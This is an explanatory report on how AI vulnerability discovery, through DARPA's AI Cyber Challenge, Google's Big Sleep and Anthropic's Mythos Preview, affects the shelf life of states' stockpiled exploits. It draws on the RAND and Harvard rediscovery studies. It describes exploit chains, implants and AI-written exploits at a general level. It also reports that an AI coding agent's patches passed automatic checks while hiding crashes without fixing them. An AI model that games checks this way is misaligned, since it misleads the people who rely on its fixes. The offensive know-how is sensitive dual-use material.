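# AI vulnerability discovery and the shelf life of stockpiled exploits

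## What a stockpiled exploit is and how long it used to last

A stockpiled exploit is a way of breaking into a computer system that an organisation keeps secret and saves for a future operation. Intelligence services and armed forces hold such exploits for espionage and sabotage, and a small industry develops and sells them. Each exploit relies on a mistake in the target's software. Once the software's maker has fixed the mistake and the target has installed the fix, the exploit no longer works there, and its owner needs another.

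AI systems now find and repair software flaws at scale. Stockpiled exploits will expire sooner if the flaws they depend on are among those found, but their owners will also replace them sooner if AI helps attackers find new flaws. Judging which effect is larger requires knowing how long exploits lasted before AI. The best-known public evidence comes from two 2017 studies, whose estimates of how quickly exploits are lost differ by a factor of two or more.

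### From flaw to stored capability

All large programs contain mistakes. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the American research institute RAND, cites estimates of 3 to 20 mistakes per 1,000 lines of code, falling to a tenth or a hundredth of that after thorough review. Only some of these mistakes matter for security. A vulnerability, or flaw, is one that lets someone make the software do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is a working method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

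Turning a flaw into an exploit takes several steps. The researcher first has to work out whether the flaw can be used in an attack. One team in the RAND study found a way to make a system run any program stored in a particular location, but it needed further flaws to put a program there. Such attacks often require an exploit chain, a sequence of exploits that must all work. The next step is a proof of concept, code showing that the attack succeeds on one version of the software. An operator needs more, because the target may run a different version in a different configuration. Some developers keep a spreadsheet of the possible combinations and test each one about 1,000 times, but these tests only show that the exploit works in a laboratory.

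An exploit also provides little beyond access. A separate program, the implant, copies files or alters the machine's settings, and it stays on the system after the exploit has let it in. For sabotage, building the implant can take most of the effort. Stuxnet, the worm that destroyed uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, used four flaws in Microsoft products for which no fix existed, but its makers, reportedly the United States and Israel, needed engineers as well as hackers. In *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Smeets, who studies cyber conflict at ETH Zurich, says they mapped the plant and then rebuilt its equipment, using centrifuges from Gaddafi's Libya, to test the code. A state therefore stores an exploit or a chain of exploits, an implant, and a good deal of knowledge about one target. The time needed to replace a lost capability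 includes both finding a new flaw and getting a tool ready for that target again.

A stockpiled exploit is valuable because it is secret. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's vendor does not know about, or an exploit for one. No fix exists, so the exploit works even against a target that installs every update on the day it appears. Once the flaw is public, it becomes an n-day. There is usually a fix by then, and the exploit works only on systems that have not installed it. Most attackers can manage with n-days, but zero-days matter against careful targets, and their buyers usually demand to be the only customer. An exclusive sale cannot stop others from finding the flaw, however, because it is in every copy of the product. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) observe in *Taking Stock*, a Harvard study, that the chance of someone else finding it grows each day.

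### How an exploit expires

An exploit's shelf life is the time from when it is ready to use until it no longer works on its intended target, and its expiry rate is the chance per year that it stops working. The best-known cause of expiry is rediscovery, or bug collision, in which a second party independently finds a flaw that someone already holds. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other. Rediscovery disables an exploit only if a finder tells the vendor and the target then installs the fix. Finders commonly tell the vendor through coordinated disclosure, in which they report the flaw privately and it is published after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days. A rival intelligence service may instead keep quiet and use the flaw, in which case the first holder still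 has a working exploit, but people in the first holder's own country are exposed to attack.

Programmers also remove flaws without noticing them when they rewrite a component, and no security notice goes out. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stop working this way. The RAND data do not fully support this. Of 207 exploits, 21 had stopped working because of a rewrite, while 75 relied on flaws that outsiders had made public, and the status of another 24 was uncertain. Rewriting sometimes helps the exploit's holder, too. One flaw in the collection was useless in the 32-bit version of a system, became exploitable when the 64-bit version came out, and survived for more than five years.

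A new general protection can defeat a whole class of exploits without fixing the underlying flaws. With stack cookies, for example, the program places a check value next to a region of memory that attackers often try to overrun, and halts if the value has changed. Flaws that the developers in the RAND study found in 2010 fared worse than those from any other year. One possible explanation is the protections that arrived from 2011 onwards, including stack cookies.

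Owners can also lose an exploit by using it, because the attack may give the target a copy. The loss is not automatic. Hall and Rowe's *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* lists what the victim has to do: detect the attack, find the flaw behind it, take the weapon apart, and write and apply a patch. Attackers can delay detection. Stuxnet wrecked centrifuges in a seemingly random pattern, and by Smeets's account many Iranian scientists thought they were looking at ordinary failures. Owners can also lose exploits to theft, as the US National Security Agency (NSA) did when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tools. One of those tools later made the WannaCry worm possible.

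An exploit stops working against a target that replaces the vulnerable equipment, even if the flaw is never fixed. Other exploits can last as long as anyone runs the product. Thirteen of RAND's exploits were "immortal" in this sense, because the vendor had stopped issuing updates. Industrial control systems are a likely place to find such exploits, since they often have to keep old versions in place.

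Smeets argues that cyber weapons are transitory, meaning that they can do harm only temporarily, and that this differs in kind as well as degree from the ageing of other arms. The United States maintains nuclear weapons that are decades old, but maintenance cannot preserve an exploit once the target has fixed the flaw. How quickly a cyber weapon loses its effect depends on the type of flaw, the means of access, the payload, the attacker and the defender. Without assuming a particular lifespan, Smeets concludes that transitoriness favours great powers, changes states' incentives to cooperate on offensive operations, and requires a different pattern of funding from that of conventional weapons. It may also help explain why states have used cyber weapons so much less than espionage tools.

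### RAND's 207 exploits

Ablon and Bogart obtained the records of a working exploit developer, which outsiders rarely see. They call the group BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of its researchers had worked for states, and states used many of its products, so the collection is a fair proxy for part of a national stockpile. It covers 2002 to 2016 and omits 20 to 30 exploits that BUSBY considered too sensitive to share.

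For each exploit, three analysts tried to establish when BUSBY found the flaw, when the exploit became reliable, and when, if ever, somebody else made the flaw public. To find the last date, they searched the public catalogues, including the list of CVEs (the identifiers given to disclosed vulnerabilities), and then mailing lists. A few flaws turned up on the mailing lists, described as ordinary bugs by people who had not noticed the security problem.

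The survival analysis uses the 127 exploits with adequate dates. About half were still unknown to the public when the data ended, so averaging only the completed lifespans would have given too low a figure. Ablon and Bogart instead used the methods medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than 1.51 years after they were found, half lasted less than 5.07 years, and a quarter lasted more than 9.53 years. To estimate the mean, they had to extend the survival curve past the end of the data by assuming a constant risk of discovery, which gave 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8.

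The type of flaw, the platform, whether the source code was open or closed, and the class of exploit had no statistically significant effect on how long an exploit lasted. But so few exploits in each category had died that a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Exploits bought from outside researchers did badly. Seven of the nine had died, after an average of about 1.4 years.

The median time from finding a usable flaw to having a working exploit was 22 days. Developers finished 71% of exploits within a month, and the slowest took 955 days. These figures cover only part of the time needed to replace an exploit. They exclude work on the implant and the search for the flaw, which people in the trade said generally takes longer than building the exploit.

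### Why 5.7% and 6.9 years do not match

RAND's other main figure is a collision rate of 5.76% a year, which does not convert into the 6.9-year mean life. A stockpile that lost 5.76% of its contents every year would have a mean life of about 17 years, while a mean of 6.9 years implies a loss of roughly 13.5% a year.

The 6.9-year figure is for individual exploits, each tracked from its own date of discovery, while the 5.7% figure is for a stockpile that its owner checks once a year. Ablon's slides for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* describe the procedure. At the end of a set interval, such as 365 days, the owner calculates the percentage of stockpiled exploits that others have found and published, then removes those exploits. The owner adds new finds during the next interval and repeats the process. The collision rate is the median of the resulting percentages.

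Several features of that procedure pull the figure down. The store includes exploits of uncertain status and exploits lost to rewrites, which the survival analysis excluded. An exploit that arrives in November has only weeks to die before the December count. Using the median also plays down the bad years, and there were some, because the standard deviation across years was 6.79 percentage points, larger than the median itself. The interval between checks matters just as much, since the rate is 0.87% with a check every 90 days and 40% with a single check after 14 years.

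Neither number exactly measures shelf life. The 6.9 years is the expected time until the public learns of the flaw. It overstates how long an exploit keeps working on an up-to-date target, because it leaves out exploits that stopped working when the code was rewritten. It understates how long an exploit keeps working on a target that is slow to install fixes. Anyone who uses either figure in a formula for expiry has to say whether they mean the time until the flaw is public or the time the exploit keeps working, and on which kind of target.

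### Rediscovery in public bug reports

Herr and colleagues had no secret exploits to study, so they used the bug databases of four widely used pieces of software to measure how often two different parties had reported the same flaw. They counted a record as rediscovered if it credited independent finders or if staff had merged someone else's report into it. They included only flaws rated high or critical, except for OpenSSL, where they also included medium-severity flaws.

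| Software | Period | Flaws in sample | Reported by more than one party | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are the revised figures of October 2017. The first version came out in July, and within days Herr and Schneier acknowledged two mistakes in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017). The revised report explains that many "duplicates" in the Chrome database came from Google's own automatic testing system or were repeat reports from one person. The Chrome rate depended on how the data were cleaned. An interim count, which Herr, Ablon and colleagues presented the same year in the joint talk *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, put it at 6.2%. The OpenSSL rate rests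 on two cases and very patchy records. For example, OpenSSL's own page credits only one of Heartbleed's two finders.

The gap with RAND's figures is widest over short periods. Three months after the first report, a second party had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws, compared with RAND's 90-day figure of under 1%.

Much of that follows from how each study chose its flaws. The Harvard data contains flaws that bug hunters or the vendor's own testing had already found, so they are the kind such people find. RAND started with flaws that a specialist team had picked for exploits, and checked whether the public later found them too. The tools probably differed as well. Many bug hunters use fuzzers, programs that feed software junk input until it crashes, and two people running similar fuzzers on the same browser will tend to find the same faults. People in the exploit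 trade told Ablon and Bogart that manual analysis often finds different flaws from fuzzing. The public data may show the same effect. The bug-bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that more than one person found 16.9% of its most severe flaws and 28.1% of those one tier down.

Each method has its own errors. The Harvard method counts rediscoveries only until the vendor publishes a fix, because after that nobody has a reason to report the flaw again. It therefore misses some rediscoveries. It also counts some reports that aren't truly independent, because one find draws other researchers to the same code. RAND misses flaws that vendors fixed without saying so and flaws that other finders kept to themselves. Its data are also private, and Herr and colleagues complain, with some justification, that nobody can replicate the result.

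The rate that matters most to a government is how often a rival's secret researchers find the same flaws as its own researchers. Neither study measured this. Ablon and Bogart used public discovery as a stand-in, an assumption they called weak.

### What people took the figures to mean

Ablon and Bogart thought their numbers gave some support to keeping exploits. A low collision rate suggests either that flaws are plentiful, so disclosing one protects users only a little, or that they are hard to find, so a rival is unlikely to find the same one. They also gave the opposing view that any chance of an adversary finding the flaw may be too much when the damage could be severe. They advised planners that a few spare exploits for each product should be enough, but that a plan relying on one specific zero-day should be short-term.

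The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is the US government procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for operations. Critics suspected it of favouring secrecy. In *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, Clary (2017) read RAND's results as a sign that government agencies "may be stockpiling just enough", but noted that the study did not cover stolen tools.

The Harvard figures supported the opposite conclusion. Herr told CyberScoop that if rediscovery is this common, governments should keep fewer flaws or more aggressively examine each decision to keep one. In the report's example, Android had 287 recorded high- and critical-severity flaws in 2016, of which others would have found 17 at a rediscovery rate of 6%, or 63 at 21.9%. The July version had also suggested that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in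 use each year. The revision dropped that calculation, stating instead that no public research shows how government-held flaws differ from the rest and that the authors can make no strong claim about an intelligence agency's stock.

RAND's data are the closer match for how long a state's exploits last. The Harvard rates are better read as a measure of how fast many searchers work through the same popular software. Both are historical baselines, since RAND's records stop in March 2016 and the bug reports in 2017, when the searchers were people using fuzzers. How often two parties find the same vulnerability depends on how many are looking, what tools they use and which code they search, all of which have since changed.

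## The view that AI-equipped defenders will empty the stockpiles

A secret flaw is worth keeping only while other people are unlikely to find it. Before AI, a good exploit developer could reasonably expect that they wouldn't. Fuzzers caught many mistakes, but only skilled people reading the source code could find the rest, and there were too few of them to read everything. Several software vendors and AI developers now argue that AI can do this reading cheaply and at scale. If they are right, vendors will find and fix many of the flaws that states are holding, without knowing which ones those were.

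### Why cheap discovery should favour defenders

*The zero-days are numbered*, by Firefox's maker Mozilla, explains why attackers have had the advantage. An attacker needs only one usable flaw and can have experts spend months looking for it, while the defender has to protect the whole program. Vendors of heavily attacked software therefore gave up on eliminating exploits and tried to make them so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them, and even those attackers would hesitate to waste one. States could still build stockpiles, because experts could find flaws that automated tools could not. If AI can find everything an expert can, a vendor can cheaply find a flaw that took an attacker months to find.

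Vendors also have some advantages over outsiders. The vendor of a commercial product has the source code, while an attacker may have only the compiled program that customers receive. Vendors can scan each new version before releasing it, so some flaws never reach the public. A single fix also disables every exploit that relies on the flaw, which may take an exploit away from several states at once.

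Defenders can disable an exploit chain, which relies on several flaws, more easily than an exploit that relies on one. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, which separates the site from the rest of the computer, so attackers try to combine a flaw in the code that displays web pages with another in the sandbox. Mozilla's developers can break the chain by fixing either flaw.

Mozilla claims that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. Its developers reason that because people designed Firefox in modules so that others could understand it, any person or machine that reasons as well as an expert should be able to find its flaws. They had seen no AI-discovered flaw that an elite researcher could not have found. The claim also depends on how many new flaws programmers add. Mozilla warns that as AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complex for people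 to follow, and flaws could then multiply as fast as the tools find them.

### Who holds the view, and how firmly

The market-research firm Forrester takes this view furthest in *Project Glasswing*, a list of predictions it published after the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Forrester forecast that states would shift "from hoarding to racing" within 6 to 18 months. It said that stockpiles built over decades were "about to be useless" because they depended on flaws that others would struggle to find. It expected states to use their exploits while they still worked, either to steal data or to plant footholds for later.

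Forrester infers this forecast from what Mythos Preview could do and offers no evidence about what any state holds. The forecast also fits poorly with Forrester's other predictions that volunteer open-source maintainers will become the bottleneck and that reports will overwhelm the CVE system. An exploit keeps working until the target installs a fix, so if repairs are as slow as Forrester expects, stockpiles should lose their value more gradually than it predicts.

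Anthropic is more cautious about timing. *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the company's programme for sharing Mythos Preview with defenders, called the programme a step towards giving them "a durable advantage". By June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic hoped for a permanent one. The company's own researchers expect a difficult period first. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compare language models with fuzzers, which people once feared would help attackers. They did, but they are now a standard part of defence. The researchers expect language models to follow the same course, though they think attackers could benefit more in the short term if AI companies release the models carelessly. Anthropic sells these models to defenders, so it has a commercial interest in the optimistic forecast.

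Schneier, who worked on the Harvard rediscovery study, agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly (*Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, 2026). That is realistic for a browser that updates itself, but much less so for a power station's control system.

### How an AI system finds, confirms and fixes a flaw

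Unlike a fuzzer, a language model can read the code, work out what might go wrong, and test the idea. Carlini and colleagues describe using Mythos Preview this way.

They put the program and its source code in an isolated container with no internet connection. The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that processes data from the internet gets a 5. Many copies of the model then work in parallel, starting with the highest-rated files. Each copy takes a different file so they do not all find the same flaw.

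Each copy of the model reads the code, forms a hypothesis about a flaw, and runs the program to check it. If the result is unclear, the model can add code that records what the program is doing, or step through it with a debugger. It repeats this until it concludes that there is no flaw or writes a report with a reproducible demonstration. Another copy then judges whether the flaw is real and important. Human specialists check the most serious findings before anyone contacts the software's maintainers.

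The demonstration matters because language models also report flaws that do not exist. Memory errors are easy to confirm because a tool called AddressSanitizer detects when a program reads or writes memory it should not. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox, and all of them were real. Logic errors, such as a missing permission check, are harder to confirm because the program does not crash.

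A flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, shows the benefit of reading the code. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into numbered slices and uses the number 65,535 to mark areas that don't belong to any slice. Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, so no slice ever gets that number. In a frame with 65,536 slices, one does, and the program then writes outside its allotted memory. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the problem, because random changes to a video file are very unlikely to produce such a frame. Someone reading the code can spot the problem by noticing that the slice counter has no upper limit.

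To fix a flaw, an AI system works back from the input that triggered it to the cause and drafts a change to the code. It then rebuilds the program and checks that the same input no longer triggers the flaw. Most systems also run the project's own tests to see whether the change broke anything else. When a check fails, the model receives the error and tries again. Some systems ask another model to judge the patch, or fuzz the repaired program for a few minutes to see if the flaw remains in another form.

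### The AI Cyber Challenge

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a two-year competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, to test whether AI systems could find and patch software flaws on their own. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems worked on open-source software such as curl, systemd and Wireshark for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers had planted flaws in the code, most of them written by hand and inspired by earlier flaws, and they awarded more points for patching a flaw than for demonstrating it.

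According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems analysed 54 million lines of code, found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and patched 11. Teams submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes.

Accounts of the final differ on whether the systems found 77% or 86% of the planted flaws. The lower figure comes from the slides DARPA's programme manager showed at the award ceremony, which gave the number of planted flaws as 70 (Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*). DARPA later corrected this to 63.

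| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, as first announced | Final, as corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

The 68% is a share of all 63 planted flaws, although DARPA's article describes it as a share of those the teams identified. The teams patched 80% of the planted flaws they found.

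DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per task, which Carney's slides define as the cost of one success. A success could be a demonstration of a flaw, a patch, a correct verdict on someone else's bug report, or a bundle linking several of these, so finding and fixing one flaw could count as several successes. The teams spent $359,000 in total and found 72 different flaws, planted and real, which is roughly $5,000 per flaw. That figure includes a good deal of duplicated work, since seven teams were searching the same code.

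Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the systems' code and the competition's records to explain the scores. Several of the researchers are at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team. They ran a standard fuzzer on the 63 planted flaws under ideal conditions, and it found 34. The competing systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, which the researchers credit largely to language models. The models could, for example, produce input in complicated formats or pass a check that random input would almost never satisfy.

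Fifteen of those 22 flaws were in tasks where the systems could see a recent change to the code. A vendor checking a new release can also see what changed, so this result supports the argument that AI can keep new flaws out of software. It is weaker evidence that AI can find the flaws that long-lived exploits rely on, which have sat for years in code nobody is changing.

Reliability affected the scores as much as skill did. The second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through the final, and a bug prevented another team from submitting most of its patches. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

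Patches were the weakest part. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, a demonstration of each planted flaw and asked it for a fix. It produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 of the 63 flaws, but human reviewers accepted its fixes for only 33. Some of the rejected patches hid the crash without fixing its cause, and some changed what the program did. About 84% of the winning team's patches were correct, against 23% for the worst of the other competing systems that the analysis singled out. After a vendor announces a fix, a bad patch may leave an exploit working, either unchanged or with a small change.

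After the final, DARPA offered the teams another $1.4 million to use their systems on important real-world software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, the database SQLite and the data store Redis, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Operators of critical infrastructure showed less interest, and Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. The software inside industrial and medical devices is also harder to search for flaws, because it is often available only in compiled form, which language models analyze less well than source code. Defenders' tools have made the least progress on this kind of equipment, which a state planning sabotage would want to exploit.

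### Big Sleep and a flaw that attackers already had

The AI Cyber Challenge tested whether AI could find flaws, but nobody knew whether any attacker was holding them. Google has described one case in which attackers apparently held a flaw that AI found. Big Sleep, an AI agent developed by Google's DeepMind and Project Zero teams, found its first real vulnerability in 2024. The following summer, Walker (2025), Google's president of global affairs, announced in *A summer of security* that Big Sleep had found CVE-2025-6965, a critical SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about. He wrote that Google had blocked an attack using the flaw before it began, and that this was probably the first time an AI agent had directly stopped such an attempt.

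*Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, an article in The Record, includes a Google spokesperson's account of the discovery. Google's threat analysts had found signs that someone was preparing to use a zero-day but could not identify the flaw. They passed the few clues they had to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find it. Google would not say who the attackers were or what the clues were, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the work the AI did.

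On Google's account, this is close to a direct example of AI making a held exploit expire. However, the searchers already knew that a flaw existed and had some idea of where to look, which sets the case apart from ordinary rediscovery. An owner who leaves an exploit untouched gives defenders no such clues. The exploit is at risk once the owner begins to prepare an operation, because analysts may now be able to find the flaw from a few traces that would once have been of little use to them.

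### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws without the kind of tip that helped Big Sleep find one. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Under Project Glasswing, the company gave access to organisations that could use the model to secure important software. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

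Anthropic designed the programme to give defenders a head start. It expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse, and wanted the most important software fixed before then. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including hardware makers and providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. In October it moved the members into a broader programme that offers vetted security teams three levels of access to its latest models.

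The choice of partners affects stockpiles as much as the model does. Several partners make the operating systems, browsers and network equipment that a spy would most want to break into, and they can fix their own code without persuading anyone else.

Anthropic reported at the launch that Mythos Preview had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Many were 10 or 20 years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The FFmpeg flaw had been exploitable for 16 years. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings.

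The ages matter because a quarter of the exploits in the RAND study lasted more than nine and a half years, and a flaw that had survived that long might have seemed safe from discovery. Neither of the two best-known examples would have been much use to a spy, though, because the OpenBSD flaw only lets an attacker crash a machine, and Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. A better example is a flaw in the file-sharing service of FreeBSD, another operating system, which let an outsider take full control of a machine without logging in. It was 17 years old, according to a security executive's opinion article in TechRadar, *Patch window is officially dead as AI finds bugs faster than humans*.

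Mozilla's results are the most detailed from any one product. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's developers wrote that a single flaw of this kind would have been a red alert in 2025. They fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

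By May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, Anthropic reported in its first progress update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had separately used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, where it flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as both real and high or critical. By October the total for the whole project had reached at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

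These totals are a poor guide to how many stockpiled exploits are in danger, because most flaws are no use to an attacker and some of the reports describe the same flaw. In November Anthropic reduced several of its open-source totals after discovering that many findings were duplicates (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Anthropic said in May that the constraint was now checking and fixing flaws rather than finding them. Schneier (2026) was more suspicious, complaining in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that the company was asking people to trust figures without seeing the details.

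### Removing whole classes of flaw

Vendors can remove a flaw without finding it. Many of the most useful exploits rely on memory errors, which occur because languages such as C and C++ let a program read and write memory with few checks. If a programmer miscalculates a position or a length, an attacker may be able to overwrite data that controls what the program does next. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors, because either the compiler rejects the faulty code or the program stops when the error occurs.

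When a vendor rewrites a component in Rust, every exploit that relied on a memory error in the old version stops working, including exploits the vendor never knew about. Exploit developers already lose some of their stock to rewritten code, and AI could make such rewrites much more common. Anthropic says that models like Mythos Preview can convert old programs to memory-safe languages.

So far the cost has kept this from happening on a large scale. Mozilla led the way in developing and adopting Rust, but says it cannot stop everything else to rewrite decades of C++. Rust also does not prevent every kind of flaw. A program that fails to check a password is just as insecure in a memory-safe language. Even memory errors can survive, because programs that deal directly with hardware need some sections where the programmer turns the protections off. Mythos Preview found a memory error in one of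 these sections in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but could not turn it into a working exploit.

General protections are an easier alternative. The chief technology officer of RunSafe Security argues in the TechRadar article that vendors can add defences to finished programs that block the exploitation of some memory errors before anyone patches them. Similar protections may explain why flaws found in 2010 fared so badly in the RAND study. But exploit developers eventually learned to get around many of those protections, so a new one is more likely to shrink a stockpile than to end stockpiling.

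### Does Mythos Preview find more flaws, or just exploit them better?

In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills, and questions whether the model was much better than its predecessors at finding them. To measure exploitation, the group combined about 15 tests, most of which require a model to build an exploit. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

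There was no comparable test for finding flaws, so Epoch AI looked at how many had become known. At 21 large organisations, the number of high- and critical-severity flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The timing fits both the release of Mythos Preview and the sudden increase in spending on the search. With $100 million in credits, older models might have found many of the same flaws. The security company AISLE says even some small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, but IBM describes how the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, to find a serious flaw in Linux in 100 runs that cost about $116 in total.

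Epoch AI's other main example is curl, a program for transferring data and one of the most heavily checked pieces of software in the world. Its maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

This is a persuasive criticism of Anthropic's marketing but a weaker one of the argument about stockpiles, which depends on whether AI of any kind finds flaws that people used to miss. If older and cheaper models can already find many of these flaws, more defenders can afford to look for them, and stockpiles are threatened by more than one company's product. The curl result may even be a sign of success, since a program that several AI tools have already searched should have few flaws left to find. But curl may also still contain flaws that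 none of these tools can detect, and a skilled exploit developer would look for exactly those. The curl result doesn't show which explanation is right.

Epoch AI did find that the search itself has probably improved, because Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than earlier models and is better at judging how serious a flaw is. Both improvements save time for the people who check the reports, whose time is now scarcer than new findings. The point about spending is harder for the optimists to answer, because if money explains most of the spring surge, exploits will keep expiring at the new rate only while somebody pays for the searching.

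The review also counts against the optimists' view because the clearest improvement is in writing exploits, a skill that attackers need. Anthropic's researchers gave two models a set of flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in Firefox and asked them to write exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

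## The view that attackers will restock faster than they lose

A state that loses an exploit to a vendor's fix can search for another flaw with the same kind of AI model that helped the vendor. If a replacement is ready within weeks, the state has lost little. Stockpiled exploits could then expire as quickly as Forrester expects without causing a shortage.

### Why a fast supply can stand in for a large store

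States hold exploits in reserve partly because finding a new flaw and building an exploit for it takes a long time. An agency that started looking only when it wanted to enter a particular network might miss its chance. If AI shortens both jobs, the agency can keep fewer exploits and build more of them as needed. It can also use them more freely, because it can replace a lost one sooner.

An attacker needs only one way in. Suppose the software on a target's network contains 100 flaws that would each let an attacker in, and defenders have a 95% chance of finding and fixing each one. On average, five flaws would remain. If the chances are independent, the probability of fixing all 100 would be about 0.6%. Defenders do better against exploit chains, but a large organisation runs software from many vendors, some of which will have searched their code far less thoroughly than Mozilla.

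The attacker still has to find one of the five. An attacker who runs the defenders' model on the same code will mostly find flaws the defenders have already fixed. To restock, an attacker needs a better model than the defenders have, earlier access to a model, or code the defenders have neglected.

Ben Buchanan and Michael Sulmeyer discussed what a state could do with such a lead in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, an April 2026 podcast interview. Buchanan was a senior White House adviser on AI and now advises Anthropic, and Sulmeyer was the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy. Buchanan said that a state with a model like Mythos Preview would "almost by definition" find vulnerabilities that no one else knows of. He expected the state to use them for espionage or to plant footholds for later, and to keep the model secret so that others wouldn't look for the same flaws.

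Sulmeyer described hacking as a race that begins when the attacker learns of a flaw. The defenders win if they find it, fix it and distribute the fix before the attacker gets in. If only the attacker has the tool and the defenders don't know about the flaw, "it's pretty open season". He also thought AI would let an agency prepare many more operations, which would give political leaders more to choose from.

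Anthropic weakened this argument in one respect by giving Mythos Preview to the vendors, who can now find many of the flaws that a state would find with it. But Buchanan thought the advantage could return. He assumed that a later model will find flaws that Mythos Preview cannot, perhaps including whole classes of mistake that people have not yet recognised as mistakes. Each improvement would then give whoever had it first a new supply of flaws until the others caught up.

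AI can also help once the attacker is inside. Around 2019, Buchanan went through the stages of a hacking operation listed in a talk by Rob Joyce, who had led the NSA's hacking unit, and concluded that AI could in theory help with every one. He now thinks the evidence is much stronger, citing a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated network intrusion that would have taken a person ten hours. Sulmeyer expected AI to help most with staying hidden after a break-in and least with the final stage, when the attacker steals data or does damage.

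If Sulmeyer is right about the final stage, sabotage will benefit less than espionage. Stuxnet's makers had to rebuild part of an enrichment plant to test their code, and a new way into the network would not have spared them that work. Buchanan was less sure that this stage would stay hard. He recalled that Russia caused a blackout in Ukraine manually in 2015 and tried again a year later with an automated tool, which worked poorly. He thought Mythos Preview, or the model after it, might be able to manipulate industrial controllers.

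### The NSA and Mythos

The best public evidence that a major holder of exploits wants AI for attack is a report that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. The report, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), came out within two weeks of the model's announcement. The Department of Defense, which oversees the NSA, was then calling Anthropic a supply chain risk and had told its vendors to stop dealing with the company.

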